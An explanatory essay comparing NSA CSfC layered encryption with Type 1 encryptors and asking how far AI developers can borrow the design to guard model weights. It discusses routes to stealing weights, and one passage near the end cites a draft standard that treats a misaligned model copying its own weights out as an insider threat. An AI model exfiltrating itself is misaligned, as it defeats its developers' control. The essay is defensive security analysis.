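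A unit in combat may not be able to go without its link while one layer is broken, because losing it could lead to deaths. In July 2024 the NSA approved a Tactical Capability Package for portable equipment on the battlefield. The NSA's Enterprise Gray annex describes ways for a site to keep its access to classified resources when part of the network fails. Backup gateways also let administrators patch one device while another carries the traffic, but they add equipment to configure, monitor and patch.

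The 2025 attacks on Cisco devices also weaken the claim that a failed link discloses nothing. The attackers deliberately crashed devices to hide what they had done, so an outage may be the last visible sign of a breach that began months earlier. Users would notice the crash immediately, as the NSA expected, but restarting the gateway might destroy the evidence. Staff therefore need to treat an unexplained crash as a possible intrusion and preserve the device's memory where they can.

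Outages can also push people toward less secure channels. If a commander cannot send an urgent classified message, someone may relay its contents over an ordinary phone. An adversary who cannot break the inner layer could cut the link in the hope of intercepting such a call.

Installing patches quickly can cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The update installed automatically, so customers could not test it first. An agency that tests each fix for a month avoids some failures of this kind but leaves a known flaw open in the meantime. If it has a backup link, it can install fixes sooner and accept an occasional failure.

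## Who checks the system, and how it compares with Type 1 devices and physical separation

Evaluators distinguish a system's strength, which is how hard it is to defeat, from its assurance. The Common Criteria, the international standard behind NIAP's evaluations, defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a product meets its security requirements. Testing a sound gateway does not make it stronger, but it gives an agency a reason to trust the gateway with secrets.

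Most of the reason to trust a Type 1 device comes from one long certification by the NSA. CSfC divides the checking among manufacturers, commercial laboratories, the NSA and the agency that uses the system, and each examines only part of it.

### How a CSfC solution wins approval

The NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* and the agency's published answers to common questions describe a process with eight main steps:

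1. Specialists from government, industry and universities write a Protection Profile for a class of product, and a manufacturer builds a product to match it.
2. An independent commercial laboratory tests the product against the profile. NIAP reviews the results and issues a certificate. The evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180.
3. The manufacturer signs an agreement with the NSA. The product needs both the NIAP certificate and a validation under FIPS, the federal standards for cryptography, and the manufacturer promises to fix vulnerabilities "in a timely fashion".
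4. The NSA adds the product to the Components List, where it normally stays for two or three years.
5. An agency chooses products from the list and assesses the supply chain of each one, using a process that its own Authorizing Official has approved.
6. The agency builds its solution from a Capability Package and tests it. It may hire a Trusted Integrator, a company that the NSA has vetted for this work, but it does not have to.
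7. The Authorizing Official confirms that the compliance checklist is accurate and signs the registration form. The agency sends both to the NSA with network diagrams, test results and operating plans.
8. The NSA reviews the documents and issues a letter of acknowledgment, usually valid for a year. To renew it, the agency must meet the current version of the package.

An agency that cannot meet a requirement may ask for a deviation. A review board and a technical council consider the request before the NSA decides. The letter of acknowledgment alone does not put the system into service. According to NSA briefing slides, the Authorizing Official also considers patching, user training and the security settings of the surrounding computers.

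The laboratory tests only the requirements listed in the profile, because NIAP requires exact compliance with it. For VPN gateways, those requirements come mainly from a general profile for network devices. Under that profile, the evaluators check documented functions, search public sources for known vulnerabilities, and attempt attacks that need only a basic level of skill and resources. The manufacturer does not have to hand over its source code. The NSA makes some of the profile's optional requirements compulsory for CSfC products, but the laboratory still does not try to simulate attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

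Patching also creates a problem, because the laboratory tests one version of the software. An agency that installs every fix promptly may soon be running code that no laboratory has examined, but staying on the tested version leaves known flaws in place. NIAP has a procedure for changes to certified products, and the NSA tells agencies to install critical patches, so in practice the certificate is better evidence about a product's design than about the exact software in use.

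The NSA's registration review is also limited, because the handbook describes a review of documents, not an inspection of the installed equipment. If an administrator reports an open port as closed, the mistake can end up in the checklist and then in the approved file. The deploying agency's own tests are the main protection against this, so it has good reason to hire an experienced integrator, even though the NSA makes that optional.

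### Who accepts the risk

The NSA divides responsibility between two officials. Its Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems approves each Capability Package and, according to the NSA, assumes the risk inherent in the published design. The Authorizing Official at the agency using the system is responsible for making sure the fielded system complies, and continues to comply, with that design.

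The Deputy National Manager accepted the risk that the design itself could fail, as it would if an adversary defeated two listed gateways that the agency had configured correctly. The Authorizing Official is responsible if an administrator exposes a management page to the internet.

Responsibility for other failures would be harder to assign. Suppose a manufacturer releases a fix, the agency's policy allows 60 days for testing, and an intruder uses the flaw to steal the agency's secrets on day 40. The agency has followed its policy, and the NSA set no deadline. The Authorizing Official would probably still be responsible, because signing the registration form also means accepting the risk of fielding the solution.

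The Authorizing Official needs to know the risks the NSA sees to make an informed decision. The NSA's risk assessment is classified, but cleared staff can request it over SIPRNet or JWICS. The public rules are also incomplete for the most sensitive uses. An earlier mobile package left Top Secret solutions to case-by-case decisions, and the NSA still asks customers whose intelligence must stay secret for a long time to contact the program office about adding pre-shared symmetric keys.

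Outsiders have little independent evidence of how well this process works. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* for the half-year to September 2021 reports 22 audits, inspections and other reviews, but the office described some of its work only in a classified edition, so a critical review of CSfC could exist without the public knowing. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the half-year to September 2023 lists an audit of how the agency manages supply-chain risk in information technology, a related subject, but not an audit of CSfC itself.

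There are also few figures on use. The NSA's fourfold increase in registered customers since 2015 is hard to interpret without a starting number, and DISA's figure of roughly 8,000 mobile users covers only one service. Neither figure measures how often registered systems fail.

### Two kinds of product, two kinds of scrutiny

The public knows which subjects a Type 1 certification covers, but not the detailed tests or their results. The comparison below therefore describes the CSfC process fairly fully, but Type 1 certification only in outline.

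| Feature | Type 1 device | CSfC solution |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | NSA certifies the whole device | Laboratories test each product; NSA approves the overall design |
| Design | Built to government requirements | Built for the commercial market |
| Tamper resistance | Part of the certification | Depends on the product and package |
| Algorithms | Classified or public | Public only |
| Keys | Mostly through government channels | Gateways agree on keys; agency runs the certificate authorities |
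| Main parts of a link between two sites | Two encryptors | Four gateways, at least two certificate authorities, and administration computers for each layer |
| Updates | Maker needs NSA approval | Agency tests and installs the manufacturer's patches |
| Handling | Individually accountable equipment | Commercial equipment, subject to the package's rules |

No public test has put both kinds of product through the same evaluation. NIAP does not evaluate government-developed products, and the specialists who write Protection Profiles do not use the NSA's Information Assurance Security Requirements Directive, which sets requirements for high-assurance government equipment. A CSfC gateway's certificate therefore does not mean that it would pass, or nearly pass, Type 1 certification.

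Much of the public comparison comes from companies that sell one option or the other. General Dynamics Mission Systems, which makes the TACLANE family of Type 1 encryptors, contrasts its "trusted supply chain" with commercial parts designed to meet market demand. The company has an interest in this argument, but its basic point is sound. The maker of a government encryptor can leave out the remote-access pages and management features that firewall manufacturers add for ordinary customers, and intruders have used such features to get in.

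The same company says that two or more layers increase overhead and latency. This is true in principle, since each layer adds headers to every packet and each gateway takes time to process the packet. Whether users notice depends on the equipment and the link. People sending email from an office probably wouldn't, but people on a ship with a slow satellite connection might.

Type 1 devices also have an advantage if someone steals them. They typically erase their keys when the case is opened, and the NSA tests that they do. CSfC packages and Protection Profiles may also require protection against tampering and stray signals, but the requirements vary. An agency can compensate by keeping its gateways in a guarded room, which is easier at a headquarters than in a vehicle near the front.

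### Keys and the people who carry them

Government control of keys has benefits and costs. Because the government generates and delivers the keys, a Type 1 device may not need to use public-key cryptography to negotiate one over an untrusted line. The device may also use classified algorithms, which would not be affected by a discovery about public ones.

But not every Type 1 device has these advantages. General Dynamics distinguishes Controlled Cryptographic Items from Cryptographic High Value Products, which have lighter handling rules, protect information up to Secret, and use only the public algorithms of the CNSA suite. If someone broke a public-key method in that suite, a High Value Product that relied on it would have no second layer. A CSfC link with a pre-shared key in one layer would be safer in that case, even though its gateways had received less scrutiny.

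Spies can also steal secret keys that have to be delivered to users. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from about 1968 until his arrest in 1985. North Korea had captured American cipher machines in January 1968, when it seized the intelligence ship USS *Pueblo*. With keys from Walker and knowledge of the machines, the Soviets could read naval messages without finding a weakness in the mathematics.

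CSfC gateways normally create fresh session keys themselves, so there is no comparable list for a clerk to copy. Modern Type 1 systems also deliver keys electronically, which has reduced the problem. In CSfC, an insider would target the certificate authority. Someone who controlled the authorities for both layers could issue valid certificates to impostor gateways, and the real gateways would accept them even if the two layers used different brands. Having separate administrators for the two authorities would make this much harder.

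### Months or years, and at whose expense

The NSA says that agencies can field CSfC solutions in months. Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, carries a stronger claim from the commercial side, that the program cuts certification from several years to months and from millions of dollars to a fraction of that. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Test Your Knowledge* counters that designing a CSfC solution can take several months and registering it even longer, whereas a customer can buy a certified Type 1 device through an existing contract.

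Both claims can be right because they assume different starting points. If no suitable product exists, getting a commercial one through a 180-day evaluation is likely to be much faster than developing a Type 1 device. If a suitable Type 1 device is already on sale, buying it may be faster than designing, testing and registering a two-layer system. Comparing the development of a Type 1 device with the configuration of listed commercial products is therefore biased toward CSfC.

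Registration does seem to be slow. FedTech's *How the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified Program Continues to Evolve* (2023), written from the perspective of CDW•G, a Trusted Integrator, argued that policy had replaced technology as the barrier to adoption and described efforts to streamline approval. CDW•G profits from CSfC and General Dynamics profits from the main alternative, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either company's sales material alone. The NSA says the time registration takes depends on the paperwork, the deviations and the priority of the mission.

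The cost comparison is less settled. Curtiss-Wright's *What is NSA Type 1 Encryption?* says that the NSA spends "many millions of dollars" a year to develop Type 1 equipment, and an article published by AFCEA, a military communications association, puts the amount at tens of millions. The price an agency pays for a Type 1 device may therefore exclude some of what the government spent developing it. Commercial manufacturers recover their development costs from banks, hospitals and other ordinary customers. But a CSfC owner has to buy twice as many gateways, run certificate authorities, read logs from both layers and renew the registration every year.

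For a small office with one link, that staff time could cost more than the equipment saves. A large organization can spread the same administrators across many sites, which makes savings like those US Southern Command projected more plausible.

Some comparisons exaggerate the burden of Type 1 handling. Many Type 1 devices are Controlled Cryptographic Items, which are unclassified until keyed, but the AFCEA article says that the devices are classified and that someone must guard them at all times. The article also warns that losing one can lead to prosecution, but a CSfC gateway holds private keys for a classified network too, and losing it is also a security incident.

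### Is layering as good as one deeply tested device?

The NSA describes CSfC cautiously, calling it "a secure alternative" and saying that layered products give "adequate protection". It does not say that the two options provide equal assurance. The agency says CSfC may be able to replace TACLANE encryptors, depending on the requirements, the Authorizing Official and other factors.

Supporters of commercial products can point to the number of people who test them. In *The Myth of Consumer-Grade Security* (2019), security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that customized security is more expensive because it is unique and less secure because it is "nonstandard and untested". He was opposing proposals to weaken consumer encryption, not assessing CSfC. His point about wide use still applies, since researchers without access to Type 1 devices can buy a commercial gateway and look for flaws in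 it.

Attackers can buy widely used commercial products too, and they may find it worthwhile to spend months searching for a flaw because the same flaw may open thousands of networks. Type 1 equipment is tested by the NSA's own specialists, who examine it in ways that a commercial laboratory does not. This is deep testing by a few experts with access to the design, whereas commercial products are tested broadly by many people who usually lack that access. Either group can miss flaws that the other would find.

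The best argument for Type 1 is that deep certification should find rare and subtle flaws. The best argument for CSfC is that a second layer protects the data when testing misses one, and that a manufacturer can fix a commercial product quickly. A rough calculation brings these considerations together. Let *f* be the number of usable flaws that appear in a device each year, and let *D* be how long each stays open, in years. If the flaws seldom overlap, the share of time during which one device is vulnerable is about:

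*p* = *f* × *D*

Suppose a Type 1 device develops a usable flaw once in ten years, and replacing or recertifying it takes two years. Then *p* is 0.1 × 2, or 20%. If each commercial gateway develops two such flaws a year and the agency fixes each in 30 days, *p* for one gateway is 2 × 30/365, or about 16%. But an attacker needs both gateways to be vulnerable at once. The formula for joint failures gives the share of time when they are, with ρ again as the correlation between them.

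| Illustrative case | Average exposure per year |
|---|---|
| Type 1 device, fixed in two years | 73 days |
| Type 1 device, fixed in six months | 18 days |
| Two commercial gateways, independent | 10 days |
| Two commercial gateways, ρ = 0.3 | 25 days |

Nobody has published measured values for these quantities, and a real attacker also has to discover the flaw and reach it. But the example shows that the dispute depends on repair time and the correlation between layers, as well as the number of flaws. The example's Type 1 device has one-twentieth as many flaws as a commercial gateway, yet CSfC still comes out ahead if the government takes two years to make repairs. If repairs take only six months, the Type 1 device beats the correlated pair but not the independent one.

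Speed of replacement has become more important since December 2026. According to Otto, the NSA stressed in its advisory on post-quantum cryptography that the ability to replace a system's cryptography matters as much as its strength, since equipment bought today may stay in service for years. Like old Type 1 devices, commercial gateways that can't accept new algorithms will need to be replaced. CSfC should make this faster because an agency can buy a newer gateway from the Components List without waiting for a government development program. That advantage depends on manufacturers having post-quantum products ready and agencies having money to buy them.

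Layering can therefore be as good as a Type 1 device, but only for an agency that keeps the layers independent and repairs them quickly. A disciplined headquarters with monitoring staff may well meet those conditions. A small unit that installs its gateways and then seldom touches them would probably be better off with a Type 1 device, because that device depends less on its user for maintenance.

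### When the alternative is no encryption at all

Type 1 devices and CSfC both let a classified network send traffic over cables that the agency doesn't control. An agency can instead keep the network physically separate. Within a base, it may send unencrypted classified traffic through a protected distribution system, which is a cable inside a hardened or alarmed conduit that staff inspect. Between distant cities, guarding the whole route is usually impractical. The NSA sees a "strong business case" for replacing protected distribution systems with CSfC, but advises agencies to do their own cost analysis.

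The remaining option is to have no line between the sites. Staff then carry data by hand, or the sites simply do without each other's information. The four arrangements leave very different opportunities to an adversary who controls whatever connects the sites:

| Adversary's aim | Type 1 link | CSfC link | Protected cable, no encryption | No line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Must defeat the encryptor or its keys | Must defeat both layers | Can read everything if the tap goes unnoticed | Nothing to intercept |
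| Learn who is communicating and when | Often possible | Often possible | Possible | Not possible from a line |
| Attack equipment remotely | Can send packets to the encryptor | Can send packets to the outer gateway | May reach the classified computers directly | No remote path |
| Save traffic for later decryption | Possible | Possible | Unnecessary | Nothing to save |
| Cut communication | Possible | Possible | Possible | No line to cut |

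A protected cable is the weakest of these options once an adversary reaches it, because its security depends on guards and alarms rather than encryption. It protects well against a distant adversary who has no access to the cable. An agency that runs encrypted traffic through a protected cable gets both kinds of protection, at additional cost.

Encryption also stops at each gateway. If traffic from site A to site C passes through a classified network at site B, the equipment there may decrypt it and encrypt it again. An intruder at B could then read it without breaking the encryption on either link. This can happen with either Type 1 encryptors or CSfC gateways. An agency can avoid it by building a direct tunnel between A and C or by encrypting the data separately between applications.

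Physically separating a network removes a remote attacker's usual way in, but people still need to bring in software updates and take out results. In 2008, a flash drive plugged into an American military laptop in the Middle East carried malware onto unclassified and classified military networks. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, probably reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on removable drives.

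The two cases also show why isolation is better at protecting secrets than at preventing damage. Malware built to steal documents from an isolated network needs a way to send them out, which may mean waiting until someone carries another drive out of the building, while malware built to destroy centrifuges only has to get in. None of these arrangements stops an authorized user from walking out with data. In 2010 the army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet onto discs and a memory card.

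### Whether an encrypted network is "air-gapped"

People sometimes call SIPRNet and similar networks air-gapped, meaning that an ordinary computer on the internet cannot connect to them. RFC 4949, the internet's standard security glossary, reserves the term for two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only when a person moves it.

A CSfC link between sites does not meet that definition. An unbroken physical path runs from the public network through the outer gateway, the Gray network and the inner gateway to the classified computers, and the gateways forward authorized packets automatically. An adversary with a usable flaw in each gateway could follow that path from another country without inside help. On a link with a Type 1 device, one flaw might be enough. A network with a real air gap has no gateway, so gateway flaws could not create a remote route into it.

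"Cryptographically separated" is a more accurate description. One CSfC installation can carry traffic for networks of several classification levels over the same physical infrastructure, and encryption and configuration keep them apart. This can be a reasonable design, but its security depends on equipment working correctly, not on the absence of a connection.

The distinction affects how an agency runs the computers inside the network. Staff who believe that nothing outside can reach a network may leave old software unpatched or give every user broad access. If the network has an encrypted link, one infected computer can spread malware through the tunnels to another site. Both gateways would encrypt and deliver the malware because it comes from an authorized address and looks like legitimate traffic.

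## Whether the model suits private AI developers

An AI developer's most valuable secret may be the set of files that holds a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Developers move these files between data centers, sometimes over lines that other companies own, and the NSA designed CSfC to solve a similar problem.

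A developer that runs classified work for an agency can use CSfC itself. One that wants to protect its own model weights can copy most of the design, but it won't get the NSA's approval or classified advice. Two encrypted tunnels would also close only a few of the routes a thief could take to the weights.

### Classified work under contract

The NSA says CSfC's typical customers are the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the armed services and other federal bodies involved with National Security Systems. Under US law, these systems can include ones that contractors run for agencies. An AI developer that hosts a model for Secret or Top Secret work could therefore send the traffic through a registered CSfC link.

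The developer first has to become a cleared contractor:

1. A government contracting office, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees cleared companies, then confirms that the company needs classified information to perform a classified contract, as DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* explains. A developer cannot get a clearance merely because its models are valuable.
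2. If foreign investors could influence the company, it may have to accept a plan that limits their influence. DCSA's specialists review the computer-security part of such plans. This could matter to AI developers that have raised money abroad.
3. DCSA assesses the company's classified computers and authorizes them. DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* gives the agency's caseload as about 6,000 classified systems, for which it acts as the Authorizing Official.
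4. If the system has to connect to a government network, DCSA can sign an agreement with the official responsible for that network. Its inspection teams also check contractor systems that have approval to connect to military networks such as SIPRNet.

The CSfC link then goes through the usual registration, presumably with DCSA or the government customer accepting the risk of fielding it.

These measures protect only the copy of the model used for government work and the classified prompts and answers it handles. In 2024 Microsoft installed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no connection to the internet, while OpenAI continued to serve GPT-4 to the public from ordinary data centers. A spy who wanted the weights therefore had no reason to attack the classified copy.

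### Borrowing the design for a company's own weights

The legal definition of a National Security System depends on whom the system serves. Model weights that a company holds for its own business fall outside it, even if a foreign army wants them. The NSA evidently expected outsiders to use its designs, because the cover of its March 2012 draft warned that any use beyond National Security Systems and appropriate Pentagon systems "shall be done at the data owner's own risk".

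In CSfC an NSA official accepts the risk that the published design is inadequate. A private company has nobody to play that part. The rest of the model divides fairly cleanly into what the company can copy and what it must replace or do without:

| Part of CSfC | For a developer protecting its own weights |
|---|---|
| Capability Packages and Protection Profiles | Free to read and follow |
| Products on the Components List | Mostly on sale to any business |
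| Different makers, separate keys, separate administrators | Can copy |
| Authorizing Official | Company's own security chief |
| Registration and yearly renewal | Unavailable; an outside auditor could do similar work |
| Risk notifications from the NSA | Makers' alerts and CISA's public warnings |
| NSA-approved generation of pre-shared keys | Commercial generator that has passed a FIPS validation |
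| Classified risk assessments | Unavailable |
| NSA's acceptance of the design risk | Unavailable |

The most serious loss is probably the risk assessments, since they describe the weaknesses the NSA thinks remain after a customer has followed every rule. Hiring one of the NSA's Trusted Integrators would not make up for losing them. The NSA requires an integrator's staff to hold clearances so that they can receive the assessments, but the staff may not share the contents with an uncleared client. A developer with government contracts may employ a few people who have read an assessment but cannot discuss it with the colleagues who protect the weights.

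Registration is easier to imitate. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, has outlined several ways to check AI developers' security, including a government program that authorizes developers for federal use and an industry consortium that certifies its members. Either could provide the outside review that a private two-layer link lacks. Without that review, a company can put off an inconvenient upgrade for years, whereas an agency has to meet the current package to renew its registration.

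*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft by a nonprofit task force, is the most detailed attempt to apply the NSA's approach to AI companies. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels for AI systems, and it describes a system that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft calls for at least two encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between a developer's facilities, and cites the NSA's CSfC handbook for this "Rule of Two". The acknowledged contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

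The task force copied only part of the NSA's diversity rule. It defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, and its control on diversity doesn't require different operating systems or cryptographic libraries. Two brands of gateway running the same firewall software would satisfy that control, even a pair that the NSA's operating-system rule excludes, such as PacStar and Cisco. A developer that buys two encryptors should follow the NSA's full rule, which costs little more and removes the most obvious shared flaws.

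In other respects the draft is stricter. It sets FIPS 140-3 Level 3 as the minimum for each encryptor, which requires the device to detect and respond to tampering. Thiergart and colleagues regard Type 1 encryptors as a higher standard still, but only the government and its contractors can obtain them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against their assumed adversary, which they compare to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

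A private company also gains some freedom by staying outside the program. It can require ML-KEM in both layers now, while the March 2026 packages still list it as an objective. It can use a post-quantum method outside CNSA 2.0 in one layer, such as Classic McEliece, which relies on error-correcting codes, so that the two layers do not both depend on lattices. It can also buy products that are not on the Components List, but must then assess their security itself.

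### Whether the encryptors can keep up

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and often of other data needed to resume training. Sending a 10-terabyte checkpoint over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. A second layer of encryption hardly changes that, because both encryptors work at the same time as the data streams through them. If both layers use MACsec and the packets are 9,000 bytes long, as they often are in data centers, the extra headers and tags take up less than 1% of the link's capacity.

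Type 1 equipment has only recently reached such speeds. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *History of TACLANE Timeline* starts with a 10 Mb/s encryptor, followed by several that ran at 100 Mb/s. At 100 Mb/s, the same checkpoint would take nine days. The company added a rugged 10 Gb/s model in 2023. Its 2024 platform covers 10 to 800 Gb/s with two cryptographic modules.

Training one model across several sites is far more demanding. The chips repeatedly combine the corrections each group has calculated, and they may sit idle if those corrections arrive late. Companies have begun to build for this. In November 2025, Microsoft described linking its AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training jobs. Developers seldom publish the capacity of such links. If one carried 100 terabits per second (Tb/s), each layer would need 250 encryptors of 400 Gb/s at each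 end, or 1,000 encryptors in total for two layers and two ends.

| Speed of each encryptor | Time to send a 10-terabyte checkpoint | Encryptors for a 100 Tb/s link, both layers and both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 40,000 |
| 100 Gb/s | 13 minutes | 4,000 |
| 400 Gb/s | 3.3 minutes | 1,000 |
| 800 Gb/s | 1.7 minutes | 500 |

It would also be hard to keep a thousand encryptors running at once. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all of them would be working only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). On average, one of the 250 parallel paths would be down. That is tolerable if the network can shift traffic to a spare path, but a training run that needed every path would be stopped about 63% of the time. Thiergart and colleagues list as an unsolved question how to arrange backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

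Routers can also encrypt a fast link themselves, without separate boxes. In 2025 Broadcom announced Jericho 4, a routing chip for connecting data centers that handles 51.2 Tb/s and applies MACsec on every port. Cisco announced the 8223, a router of the same capacity that uses Cisco's own chip and can also encrypt at full speed. If half of such a router's ports face the data center and half face the line, it can encrypt 25.6 Tb/s in each direction. Four routers would then handle one layer at one end of the 100 Tb/s link, and 16 would handle both layers at both ends.

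The small number of chip designs is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of boxes. Several router manufacturers build on Broadcom's chips, so two routers of different brands may use the same circuit for encryption. The NSA's presumption that two manufacturers' products are independent therefore looks weak at these speeds. A developer that wants two independent layers at this speed has to find out whose chip is inside each router.

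### How MACsec numbers frames on a fast link

MACsec needs one adjustment at these speeds. It numbers every frame and uses that number to generate the frame's keystream. If the sender reused a number under the same key, an eavesdropper could cancel out the repeated keystream and learn enough to forge frames.

The original standard used 32-bit numbers, which allow about 4.3 billion frames. On a 400 Gb/s link, the numbers run out in about ten seconds if the frames are as short as possible, and in a little over two minutes if they are ordinary 1,500-byte frames. The two devices have to agree on a new key and switch to it before then, or the sender has to stop.

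Extended packet numbering, which the standard's authors added in 2013, makes the number 64 bits long without lengthening the frame:

1. The sender counts frames with a 64-bit number and uses all of it in the encryption.
2. It puts only the lower 32 bits in the frame.
3. The receiver keeps track of the highest full number it has accepted. When the lower half falls from near its maximum to near zero, the receiver concludes that the upper half has gone up by one.
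4. The receiver decrypts and checks the frame with the full number. If it has worked out the upper half wrongly, the check fails and it discards the frame.

At 400 Gb/s a 64-bit counter would last for more than a thousand years, so administrators can renew keys on whatever schedule suits them. Both ends must support the extension. IPsec has a similar 64-bit option. A developer only needs to check for the extension when buying MACsec equipment, but a product without it would be a poor choice for a link between training sites.

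### Which thefts two tunnels would stop

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the usual starting point for judging a developer's defenses. It identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it also estimates which of these attacks different attackers could carry out, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists the first two of the report's nine categories as running unauthorized code and compromising existing credentials. An attacker who does either is working inside the developer's systems and doesn't need to intercept traffic between them.

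The same is true of most routes to the weights:

| Route | What two tunnels between sites would do |
|---|---|
| Tap on the line, or a carrier under hostile control | Hide the weights unless both layers fail |
| Flaw in one gateway | Leave one layer and one barrier in place |
| Flaw in a server or in training software | Nothing |
| Stolen login | Nothing |
| Bribed or coerced employee | Nothing |
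| Tampered chip or startup software | Nothing |
| Extra copy on a researcher's laptop | Nothing |
| Answers that the model gives to customers | Nothing |

Part of the reason is that the gateways identify each other when they set up a connection, but nothing in the design identifies the users whose traffic passes through, as the NSA noted in its 2012 draft. Traffic from a thief with a stolen login therefore looks like traffic from any other authorized source. If that thief copies a checkpoint to a second site with weaker controls, both gateways will encrypt the copy and deliver it intact.

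Extra copies of model weights have been a weakness. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the SL5 Task Force's lead said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected them to move the weights into data centers over time. Two layers of disk encryption would help if somebody stole such a laptop while it was off, but removing the weights would help however the laptop was compromised.

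The encryption also stops too early, at the inner gateway. Thiergart and colleagues want it to reach the AI chip itself. The data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it only after blocking the surrounding computer from its memory. A hacker in control of the server would find nothing readable there. But the researchers acknowledge that current chips fall short, because the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell generation depends partly on the server's main processor, and chipmakers' security claims exclude attackers who can physically open the hardware.

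A developer can get part of this benefit today by encrypting each checkpoint as a file before sending it through a single network tunnel. The checkpoint then has two layers of encryption in transit with only one set of gateways, and it stays encrypted in storage at the other end. The keys for the file and the tunnel must be independent, and the two encryption programs should not share a cryptographic library. This method works for finished files such as checkpoints, but not for the data that sites exchange continuously during a shared training run.

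### A fast link is also a way out

Weights are much larger than most secrets. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that files measured in terabytes are impossible to memorize and hard to smuggle out unnoticed. A developer can take advantage of this size by limiting how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do so.

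Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the restriction physically, by keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, with hardware that limits the outgoing data rate. At 10 megabits per second, stealing a 10-terabyte model would take 93 days, and at 1 megabit per second it would take two and a half years. Over an unrestricted link of 100 gigabits per second, it would take 13 minutes, however many layers of encryption the link used.

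The limit only works if legitimate output is small compared with the weights. A model that produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second. A thief using all of that capacity would have the weights in 29 days, and one using only a tenth to avoid attention would need 290 days. Storing the weights at lower precision could cut either figure to a quarter. A developer with many customers would therefore have to rely on monitoring as well. The paper suggests reducing the outgoing data further, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

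The draft standard therefore gives the two encryptors a more modest job than CSfC does. They protect the wider research network, including lines to remote offices, and the weights mostly do not travel over them. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly, and anything too large for the outgoing limit has to go on encrypted physical media. Even encrypted traffic from an enclave needs a protected cable once it leaves the secure area. (The authors call the whole network air-gapped, which it would not be under the internet glossary's strict definition.)

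Couriers could carry checkpoints, since moving 10 terabytes by van in six hours is equivalent to a link of almost 4 Gb/s. But they could not replace a 100 Tb/s training link, which moves more than an exabyte a day, enough to fill over 10,000 100-terabyte drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule might make training across distant sites infeasible. They suggest one speculative workaround, in which sites train separately and exchange results once a day on physical media.

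They also ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state, "even with multiple validated inline encryptors in series". The NSA has accepted two layers for Top Secret traffic since 2012, so it appears to consider them enough to prevent eavesdropping. But it accepts them for a system whose operators have clearances and whose users work inside guarded networks. For a company without those protections, eavesdropping on a fast link is less of a danger than an intruder at one end sending large amounts of data through it.

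Some attackers may not need the weights, because a competitor can train an imitation on the answers a model gives to paying customers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list outputs among the assets to protect. They also count a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out. Such a model would be running on a computer that already had the decrypted weights, so network encryption would not slow it down, though the rate limit could.

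### The case for two tunnels

In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported, citing documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped links between Google's data centers abroad. Google had not finished encrypting that traffic and sped up the work. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several large American telecommunications carriers. A developer that rents lines should therefore assume that its traffic may be intercepted.

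One working layer of encryption already stops an eavesdropper from reading the traffic. The strongest reason to add a second is that an intruder might take over the gateway, as in the Cisco and Palo Alto campaigns. If a developer has only one gateway, that intruder can read the model weights in transit and has a direct path to the company's internal computers.

Protecting a modest link with two layers of encryption costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that IAPS says a leading model costs to develop. A research office connected to a data center at 10 or 100 Gb/s needs four encryptors, some spares, and staff to run two separate certificate authorities. The developer can also add the second layer without redesigning its software, because the gateways are invisible to the programs on either side.

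Recorded traffic is less of a worry for model weights than for state secrets. The name of a spy may need protection for 50 years, but a model from 2026 will probably be worth little to a rival in 2036. A developer might therefore worry less than an intelligence agency about quantum computers that are still far off. The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 make that argument less convincing, since an adversary who could exploit them soon would get weights that were still valuable. Research methods also stay useful for longer than any one set of weights.

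### The case for spending the money elsewhere

A second tunnel reduces the chance of a kind of theft that is already rare. If, to use invented figures, the yearly chance of losing the weights is 1% through interception despite a single layer and 20% through all other routes, the total is 20.8%. A perfect second layer would cut it to 20%, while halving the chance of the other thefts would cut it to 10.9%. The true chance of interception is especially hard to estimate, because a victim may never find out. But the second layer would be the better purchase only if it were much cheaper, or if the developer had already dealt with the easier routes.

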